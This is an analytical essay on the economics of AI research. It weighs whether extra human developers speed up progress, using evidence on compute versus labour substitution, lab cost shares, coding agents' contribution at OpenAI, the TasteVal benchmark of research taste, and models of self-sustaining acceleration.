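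The study's weakest data are on research compute. Labs don't publish how much they use, so Whitfill and Wu set the amount at one third of training compute for every lab in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

A later estimate for the same company and year gives research a much larger share of compute. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Only about $500 million of that, or 9.6 per cent, went on the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. For every dollar of final training, there were about $9.40 of other research compute, compared with the 33 cents assumed in the earlier study. Wu is an author of both papers.

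The two ratios probably don't measure quite the same thing. A company may describe a large test run, or a model it later abandons, as training, but Denain and Wu would count either as research. Denain and Wu also measure dollars, while the formula uses calculations. A dollar spent on experiments probably buys fewer calculations than a dollar spent on final training, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, when runs fail and researchers stop to find out why.

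Whitfill and Wu's method holds the ratio constant, and they warn that their frontier-experiments estimate could be badly wrong if it changed. A ratio that was wrong by the same factor every year wouldn't affect σ, because the constant in the equation would absorb the error. But suppose the ratio was 1 to 3 in 2016 (an invented starting point) and rose to 9.4 to 1 by 2024. The number of frontier experiments each lab could run would then have grown by about half every year.

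That model's better fit is also no reason to prefer it. Its R² is 0.98, against 0.86 for raw compute, but a close fit is almost guaranteed because research compute is just training compute divided by three, which puts training compute on both sides of the equation. Whitfill and Wu offer a better argument, which is that accounting for training compute shouldn't change σ if the raw-compute model were right, yet σ changed enormously. But any error in the estimates of training compute also enters both sides, which could change σ even if the raw-compute model were correct.

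Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive, which seems right. Labs have used far more computing power per person as it got cheaper, but the data can't show whether this happened because chips replaced people or because useful experiments got larger.

### What AI companies spend on people and chips

A lab's accounts are a better guide than σ to the effect of a modest change in the number of researchers. If the lab spends efficiently, the percentage change in research effort is roughly the percentage change in the number of researchers multiplied by their share of research spending.

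Epoch AI broke down the costs of Anthropic and two smaller companies from China, MiniMax and Z.ai. Computing made up 70 per cent of Anthropic's expenses in 2025, 57 per cent of MiniMax's in the first three quarters of that year and 62 per cent of Z.ai's in the first half. Staff costs were 15 per cent at MiniMax and 23 per cent at Z.ai. For Anthropic, whose figures come from press reports, staff and all remaining costs made up 30 per cent.

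These totals include computing that serves customers, which is not research. If only research and development compute is counted, staff account for 25 per cent of the combined cost of staff and compute at MiniMax, 28 per cent at Z.ai and at most 41 per cent at Anthropic.

These figures need adjusting in both directions. They include final training runs, which are not experiments. Removing those runs would raise the staff share to about 30 per cent at both Chinese companies. The figures also count every employee as a researcher. If only half the staff did research, that share would fall to about 18 per cent. Z.ai's share may also be overstated because its research compute figure covers only outside suppliers, not hardware it owns.

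An older estimate, calculated in 2024 by Cottier and others at Epoch AI, is somewhat higher. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it put researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. The two estimates cover different companies and use different definitions, so the drop from a third to a quarter may not be a trend.

All of these are far below the 0.8 that Douglas and Verstyuk took from American research and development firms in general.

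| Basis of the estimate | Share for staff | Gain in research effort from 10% more researchers |
|---|---|---|
| American research and development firms, 2017 (Douglas and Verstyuk) | 80% | 7.9% |
| Anthropic, 2025 (Epoch AI) | at most 41% | at most 4.0% |
| Model development (Cottier and others) | about 33% | 3.2% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 28% | 2.7% |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 25% | 2.4% |

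If labour's share in AI research is 25 per cent and research effort triples every year, a workforce that stayed 10 per cent larger would put AI progress about 8 days ahead of where it would otherwise be.

The true effect could be smaller still if chips are scarce as well as expensive. An input's share of costs equals its elasticity only when a company can buy as much of each input as it wants at the going price. Suppose a lab spends $40 million on researchers and $60 million on chips, and would pay twice the price for more chips but can't get them. Valued at what the lab would pay for more, its chips are worth $120 million, so the researchers' share should be 40 out of 160, or 25 per cent, rather than the 40 per cent shown in its accounts. Whitfill and Wu's estimates have the same weakness because they rely on rental prices in a market that Nvidia dominates.

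### Compute and the number of research posts

The elasticity of substitution also affects how many researchers a lab would hire if they became cheaper. For a lab with a fixed research budget, the percentage by which it adds posts when pay falls by 1 per cent (d, in the earlier formula for pass-through) is:

d = staff share + (1 − staff share) × σ

With a staff share of 25 per cent, d is 0.25 if σ is 0, 1 if σ is 1, and about 2.2 if σ is 2.58. If 1 per cent more developers means 1 per cent more people qualified for research, and the supply of researchers rises 1 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in pay, pass-through would be 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 respectively.

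When salaries fall, a lab that can replace chips with people hires more people and buys fewer chips. A lab that needs a fixed number of chips for each person hires only a few more researchers and spends the rest of the savings on chips for them. Research effort still rises, but fewer of the newly qualified people find research jobs than in the first case.

High salaries don't rule out the possibility that researchers and chips are strict complements. If every researcher needs a fixed set of chips, losing a researcher leaves chips idle, so the lab will pay a lot to keep the people it has, even though hiring another adds nothing until more chips arrive.

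### Is computing power keeping up?

Labs are spending heavily on compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports from the company's filing to go public that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier. Its revenue and operating loss imply total operating costs of about $17 billion, of which computing made up 53 per cent.

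Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of that money went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. Even half of that money would exceed the $4.1 billion that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent on research compute in all of 2025.

Spending on computing has continued to grow. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter was nearly $10 billion, more than for the previous two quarters combined. In all of 2023 it was $433 million. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year, and the company has committed to about $50 billion for 2026.

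Spending overstates growth in computing power when prices rise. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts growth in compute capacity at 2.6-fold in a year, less than the growth in either lab's spending.

Staff numbers have also grown quickly, but more slowly than computing expenditure. If they are still rising as fast as in 2023–2025, computing expenditure per employee is growing by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8 a year at the two labs. On the raw-compute view, researchers have more computing power each every year, so compute is becoming less of a constraint.

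The result reverses if researchers need to run experiments near the frontier. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, though data since 2024 are scarce. Suppose that growth has continued and that the price of a calculation falls by 30 per cent a year (an invented rate). Each employee then has 1.9 to 2.6 times as many calculations as a year before, but an experiment that uses a fixed share of a leading model's training compute needs four to five times as many. The number of such experiments each employee can run therefore falls by between a third and two-thirds a year.

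Equipping a new researcher with computing power is expensive. Epoch AI estimates from the electric power of OpenAI's data centres that the company has the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Market researchers counted 7,400 OpenAI employees in the autumn of 2025, which works out to about 230 chips each. Denain and Wu assume a similar chip rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, so 230 more chips would cost $3 million to $6 million a year. Many of OpenAI's chips serve customers, so the cost of a researcher's share is lower, but it could still easily exceed the salary of all but the best-paid researchers.

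### Can better experiments stretch the chips?

The case for a bottleneck is strongest for ideas that work only at scale. As Gundlach and colleagues found, algorithmic progress has been faster for frontier models than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate what this could mean with a deliberately extreme formula, in which T is training compute:

AI capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

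Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the lab has a bigger computer. If this holds, extra researchers who ran only small experiments would either miss the important improvements or find ones that nobody could use yet.

Cunningham and colleagues also give a more hopeful explanation. Labs expected to have much more compute every year, so their researchers had good reason to focus on methods that suit large models and neglect those that suit small ones. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for methods that suit small models and find many. Past data can't confirm or rule this out, because compute has never stopped growing for long.

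Good experimental design can also let researchers learn more from the same chips. They can think harder before starting a run, drop weak ideas early, and tune a method on small models before trying it on a large one. In Whitfill and Wu's frontier-experiments model, these practices would increase x. A team that learned to get the same answer from runs half the size would double its number of useful experiments, as if the lab had doubled its research compute. Whitfill and Wu assume x stays fixed, so their estimate that researchers and compute are strict complements leaves out one of the main ways people could substitute for chips.

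This kind of saving depends more on research taste than on the number of researchers. Someone who can tell which three of thirty ideas deserve a large run saves the lab 27 large runs. Someone who contributes thirty more average ideas only lengthens the queue for compute. A compute shortage therefore raises the value of the best researchers relative to the rest, which is consistent with how labs have been paying them.

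Algorithmic progress alone may do little to relieve a shortage of computing power. Doubling efficiency halves the computing power an experiment needs, but it also lets a lab train a more powerful flagship model with the same resources. If the lab scales up its experiments along with the flagship, the two effects cancel and it can run no more frontier experiments than before. The lab could avoid this by holding its flagship at a fixed level and using the whole gain for experiments, but its competitors would probably overtake it.

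Companies behind the frontier can avoid some experiments by copying what already works, which should leave a larger share of their research compute for final training. That share was 22.6 per cent at MiniMax but only 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 per cent at OpenAI. Denain and Wu reasonably conclude that three companies are too few to tell whether the pattern holds. If copying does save compute, extra researchers may be more useful to a follower than to a leader, although they add less to the world's stock of new methods.

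### What a lab could measure

The best test would be an experiment inside a lab. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and experimental compute, then comparing their progress. They expect this to be expensive and propose two cheaper alternatives. A lab could vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, or it could ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled.

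The survey would be easy to run, but doubling the number of researchers is too small a change to reveal σ. With equal weights, doubling would raise research effort by 33 per cent if σ is 0.5 and by 47 per cent if σ is 2.58. Because of duplicated work, the difference in the rate of progress would be smaller than the difference in research effort. If λ is 0.5, progress would be 15 per cent faster with the lower σ and 21 per cent faster with the higher one, and no manager can guess that accurately. A tenfold increase in researchers would make progress 35 or 115 per cent faster, a difference people might be able to detect.

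Few labs could give a team ten times as many people, but any lab could cut a team's compute to a tenth for a few months. With equal weights, research effort would fall to 18 per cent of its former level if σ is 0.5, to 32 per cent if it is 1 and to 46 per cent if it is 2.58. The lab would have to pick the teams at random. It would also have to judge their results on full-sized models, because teams restricted to small experiments could otherwise look productive by finding improvements that disappear in larger models.

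The labs must already have some of the answer in their records. They know what they spend on researchers and on experiments, how long jobs wait for chips, and how often a result from a small run held up in a large one. Publishing the spending shares for a few years would be enough to replace the rough figures from MiniMax and Z.ai. The record of small runs would show whether x is rising, and whether it rises faster in larger teams or in teams with better researchers.

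## What happens when AI systems supply the programming labour?

Research speeds up, but by much less than the amount of extra programming would suggest. By mid-August 2026, AI systems at OpenAI were working about three hours for every hour that its research staff worked. Yet the staff's answers to a later survey imply that these systems raised research effort by only about a quarter. Google DeepMind reported in October that its progress had not sped up significantly, although AI was writing most of its production code.

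Coding agents are AI systems that write, run and correct programs with little supervision. They add programming labour to a lab far faster than hiring can, so they offer a test of whether more programmers would speed up AI research. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) reports that, before June, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation together ran for less time than its staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 working days, counted as eight hours each, for each day of human work. Combined human and agent hours per member of staff therefore at least doubled in about eleven weeks. The leading independent labs have taken between seven months and a year to double their staff.

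The test is imperfect because an hour of agent time isn't equivalent to an hour of developer time. An agent can write in minutes what takes a person a day, or spend all afternoon on a mistake that a person would have noticed at once. Agents also run on chips that the lab could have used for experiments.

### How far faster coding can speed up a project

Suppose coding takes 40 per cent of the time in a research project (an invented share), and agents make it instant. The other 60 per cent still takes as long as before, so the project runs at most 1 ÷ 0.6, or 1.67, times as fast. In general, if coding takes a share p of the time and becomes s times as fast:

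speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

| Share of time spent coding | Coding twice as fast | Coding ten times as fast | Instant coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 60% | 1.43 | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.57 | 5.00 |

The true share matters a great deal, but the labs don't appear to have published it. OpenAI has classified its agents' output by phase of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. In January 2026 most of the output was research and infrastructure code. By August technical help and the monitoring of training runs had grown noticeably, while high-level planning was still a tiny part. These figures don't measure how people spend their time, since a researcher may think about a plan for a week without using an agent.

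Agents can exceed the limit in the table by taking over work other than coding. Researchers can also start another experiment while they wait for the first to finish, if there are enough chips to run both. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the company's computing power had also grown, so agents may not account for all of the increase.

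### What OpenAI measured

In a second *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, OpenAI estimated that in October agents working without human help completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimated rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

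The formula gives a rough estimate of how much this improvement speeds up research. Suppose that coding takes 40 per cent of a project and consists entirely of two-to-four-hour tasks, that checking the agents' work takes no time, and that the researcher does every failed task by hand. The project would run 1.10 times as fast as without agents at March's success rate, and 1.23 times as fast at October's. Doubling the success rate would therefore speed up research by about 11 per cent.

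The success rates also partly depend on which tasks researchers chose to delegate. The figures understate how much the agents improved if researchers gave them harder tasks as they came to trust them, and overstate it if researchers learned which tasks to keep away from them. OpenAI cautions that the comparison doesn't isolate changes in capability. A fairer test would give the March and October agents the same few hundred tasks.

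Success also varied widely by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run models and serve them to users. Writing this code is closer to conventional software engineering than most AI research is, so specialist developers still have a clear advantage over agents in at least one kind of programming. However, the two kinds of task may differ in length, which could explain part of the gap.

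OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It needs a lot of direction. In the six months before the announcement, people intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

Researchers evidently find the agents useful, because they use far more of them every month. OpenAI's *how agents are transforming work* reports that median use, measured by the text and code the agents produced, was 56 times higher in the research department in June 2026 than in November 2025, and 27 times higher in the engineering department. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, an Epoch AI analysis by Emberson, values researchers' use at the prices outside customers pay. By this measure, the median researcher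 used just over $600 worth a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October. A tenth of researchers used at least $23,000 worth a day.

$2,400 a day comes to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. That is a tenth to a fifth of the $3 million to $6 million it would cost to rent each OpenAI employee's share of the company's chips. The growth in spending is also a poor measure of the growth in research labour, because some of the increase came from researchers switching to more expensive models.

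OpenAI's survey comes closer to measuring what the agents contribute. It asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents, and the median answers were 30 per cent of their team's compute or 40 per cent of its headcount. Let b be the elasticity of research effort to headcount, and 1 − b its elasticity to compute (this assumes a sigma of 1). If the two losses would be equally bad:

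0.6^b = 0.7^(1 − b), so b ≈ 0.41

effort with agents ÷ effort without agents = 1 ÷ 0.6^0.41 ≈ 1.23

On these answers, agents add 23 per cent to a team's research effort, as much as hiring two-thirds more people would. This matches the 1.23 above only by coincidence, because the share of time spent coding used there was invented. The value of b is close to 41 per cent, the upper limit on staff's share of Anthropic's research costs according to Epoch AI's figures. But the answers used here are medians, and the questions were hypothetical. Few researchers have ever had to run a team with 40 per cent fewer people. Some may also have assumed that they could fall back on older agents, in which case the full value of having agents is higher than estimated here.

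If agents are worth two-thirds of a person for each member of staff, and ran for 3.1 days per human working day even in August, then a day of agent time is worth about a fifth of a researcher's day. This is consistent with agents doing a lot of work that isn't the main constraint on research.

An episode in August suggests that computing power is one such constraint. OpenAI tightened security around Astra, its most capable class of models, and the chips allocated to one kind of training on those models fell by 59 per cent in a week. Work on other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity almost immediately. Researchers must have had other experiments ready, or been able to prepare them within days, so a shortage of code was not holding them back. The replacement experiments may have been less valuable, though, since researchers had not chosen to run them first.

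### Why Google DeepMind's two accounts differ

Google DeepMind assessed its own progress in October 2026, the month it published Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), the lab's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up. AI wrote most of the production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Argon scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

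Six weeks later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave AI more of the credit. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He also linked it to a faster release schedule, Google having released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs on its own.

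Both accounts could be true. Ideas get harder to find, so a lab needs more research effort every year to keep its index rising at the same rate. If AI systems supplied much of the additional effort, they were a major factor in the lab's gains even though the index rose no faster than before.

A capability index also can't detect a modest speed-up. Suppose agents raised research effort by 23 per cent, as OpenAI's survey implies, and that lambda, which measures how much faster discoveries come when effort increases, is 0.5 (an invented value). Algorithmic efficiency would improve 11 per cent faster at first, but the advantage would fade. A lab that releases a few major models a year could easily mistake such a small change for noise. The index also lags, because a model released in October depends on research from months earlier, when agents were weaker.

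Kavukcuoglu's statement gave no figure for AI's contribution, and a company that sells AI benefits from the impression that its models improve themselves. The four releases in five weeks offer different trade-offs between speed and depth and probably share much of the same research, so they aren't four separate advances. The lab could measure how much AI contributes by having randomly chosen teams work without agents for a few months, though it would have to accept slower work from them.

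### TasteVal's test of research taste

If agents remove the shortage of code, research taste becomes a larger part of what limits progress. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested one component of research taste, the ability of AI systems to design experiments and interpret the results when someone else has chosen the problem.

They wrote eight new tasks typical of AI research, such as selecting training data, training a language model and making a model resist hostile prompts. They divided the work between two agents to separate taste from programming. The model under test acted as the researcher. It described an experiment in words, read the results and decided what to try next. The second agent, which was the same in every run, wrote and ran all the code. Each run could use one H100 chip for up to 40 hours, within a total of 120 hours.

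Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia. The experts were paid to read about the subject for 4 to 16 hours, then worked under the same limits and with the same coding agent. They could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison.

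The result is a compute multiplier. If the expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and the model reached it in 20, the multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models tested, with an average multiplier of 2.3 (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37). The interval is wide because there were only eight tasks and results on individual tasks often differed by a factor of ten or more. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

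If a multiplier of 2.3 held for a whole lab, the lab would get 2.3 times as much out of every chip. With experimental compute at 75 per cent of research costs, that would raise research effort by about 87 per cent, compared with 2.4 per cent from hiring ten per cent more researchers.

The multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every 3 months since, while the quality of the models' final results has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The two trends are compatible because improvements get harder to find during a run. Suppose an expert's score rises quickly for 10 hours and then slowly for another 30. A model that is slightly better throughout might pass the expert's final score after 20 hours, which gives it a multiplier of 2, and still finish only a few per cent ahead.

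### Will research taste stay scarce?

The kind of taste that TasteVal measures is already becoming cheap. There is little reason to pay a person to choose experiments on a small, well-defined problem when a model beats the best of about three experts at a thirtieth of the cost. But frontier labs have few problems like that. Their experiments can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, and their researchers have no reliable score to aim for.

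Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, so the models had to build their own measure of success. This roughly halved the compute multipliers of the two models they tested. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. The experts also did not attempt this harder version, and if they would have done worse on it too, the models' disadvantage is smaller than it looks.

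People were still better at deciding whether a result was real. The best experts began by repeating a run to see how much its score varied by chance, then ignored any later improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated a run. This weakness matters more at a frontier lab, where a false positive in a small experiment can lead to an expensive large one. But an agent can be instructed to check for noise, so this advantage may not protect human jobs for long.

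Original ideas look scarcer. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system classify 540 of the models' submissions by how new their methods were. Most of the better ones combined published methods, some altered one, and none contained a component new to the literature. A search of about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs also found no new components. But the human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20 per cent used a standard recipe, 72 per cent combined known methods and 8 per cent altered one. Combining known methods may be the best strategy with a single chip for 40 hours, so the test can't show whether people are more inventive than models.

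TasteVal also leaves out the choice of problem, which may be the most valuable part of research taste. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue, but the reason may be safety rather than any weakness in AI's judgment. Researchers take months or years to learn whether a problem was worth choosing, so there is little data for training or testing a model on this skill. Skill at choosing problems will therefore probably stay scarce for longer than skill at designing experiments.

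### Is AI research close to sustaining its own acceleration?

Human researchers would matter much less if AI systems could keep accelerating research by themselves. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that speeds up without growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps to find further improvements. For progress to keep speeding up, this feedback must outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

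They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They estimate that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each one-unit gain on the index raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Since coding agents appeared, each one-unit gain has raised productivity by around 9 per cent.

A simplified example shows how such a threshold can arise. Suppose r, the returns to research, is 1, and researchers must improve algorithmic efficiency by 15 per cent to gain one unit on the index. Each 15 per cent improvement is then 15 per cent harder than the one before. If the better model makes research 15 per cent more productive, the next unit takes as long as the last. If it makes research only 9 per cent more productive, the next unit takes 1.15 ÷ 1.09, or 1.055, times as long. After ten units, the next one takes about 70 per cent longer than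 the first.

Cunningham and colleagues describe the calculation as rough. It assumes that a unit on the index means the same thing at every level of ability, and it relies on uncertain estimates of how fast ideas get harder to find. The 9 per cent figure is based on reports of how much faster engineers work with AI. It may overstate the effect on research as a whole, because coding faster doesn't make experiments finish sooner.

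Other data suggest that 9 per cent is too high. The compute multiplier in TasteVal has recently doubled every 3 months, or every 4.6 units on the index, so leading models have been gaining about 1.5 units a month. At 9 per cent a unit, research productivity would double in a little over five months, but OpenAI's researchers valued their agents at about 23 per cent of extra effort in total.

Even so, Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that the return per unit has been rising, and their model doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. AI can also speed up progress well before it reaches the threshold, because labs keep adding people and chips.

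Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models the human bottleneck more directly. In most models of research, enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students could do the work of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In his own model, research consists of many tasks, of which AI can perform a share α. People must do the rest, however many AI systems are available. If AI labour were unlimited, total research would reach at most:

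research ÷ research without AI = 1 ÷ (1 − α)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

Here σ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less work on another. The earlier σ compared researchers with experimental compute. If σ is 0 and AI can do 40 per cent of the tasks, the limit is 1.67, as in the coding example. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, the limit is 3.7, rising to 62 if AI can do 80 per cent of the tasks.

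In this model, acceleration sustains itself only if AI takes over tasks quickly enough and the amount of AI labour each chip delivers grows quickly enough. Tadepalli expresses both conditions as returns that must exceed 1. The central estimate is 3.45 for the first and only 1.07 for the second, and both ranges of uncertainty extend below 1. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of simulations. The model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, so the real chance of sustained acceleration is probably lower if chips don't become more plentiful.

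When Jaffe and Sherburn put their own trend for research taste into an existing forecasting model, the estimated probability that improving taste alone would cause runaway progress rose from 51 to 88 per cent. They call this a naive extrapolation, which is fair because it assumes that taste improves as quickly at a frontier lab as on small tasks with a single chip.

### What one more human developer is worth

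Tadepalli's formulas also imply how much an extra person contributes. The table assumes that σ is 0.61 and that AI supplies three times as much labour as the human staff. That ratio is invented, and it measures an agent's work by its value rather than its running time. The last two columns are scaled so that 1 is what an extra researcher would have added without AI.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Total research, relative to no AI | Added by a person who can do the human-only tasks | Added by a person who can do only what AI can do |
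|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.03 |
| 40% | 2.6 | 2.1 | 0.18 |
| 60% | 3.6 | 1.9 | 0.60 |
| 75% or more | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

When AI can do 40 per cent of the tasks, a person who can do the other 60 per cent adds twice as much as before AI, because those tasks now limit the overall work. A person who can do only the automated tasks adds less than a fifth as much as before, because AI already covers those tasks well. This difference disappears once AI can do most tasks, but by then people supply only a quarter of the labour, so a 1 per cent increase in their number raises the total by 0.25 per cent. That increase shrinks as AI labour grows.

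These figures cover labour only. Because research also needs experimental compute, the effect on research effort is smaller in every row.

The last column applies to most developers. Agents are increasingly good at writing ordinary code to a clear specification, and a lab can get more of that code by assigning chips to agents instead of hiring. The second-to-last column applies, for now, to developers who can build the systems that serve large models or can tell a real result from noise. So one more typical developer adds less to AI research than a few years ago, while one more experienced engineer or researcher may add more, if a lab has a position and enough chips for them.

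A physicist or statistician with good ideas but modest programming skills can now leave much of the coding to an AI agent, so some new AI researchers may never have been software developers. Labs could then expand research without more developers. They would still need people who can tell when an agent's code is wrong, and many of today's experts learned to do that in junior jobs, which employers are now filling more slowly.
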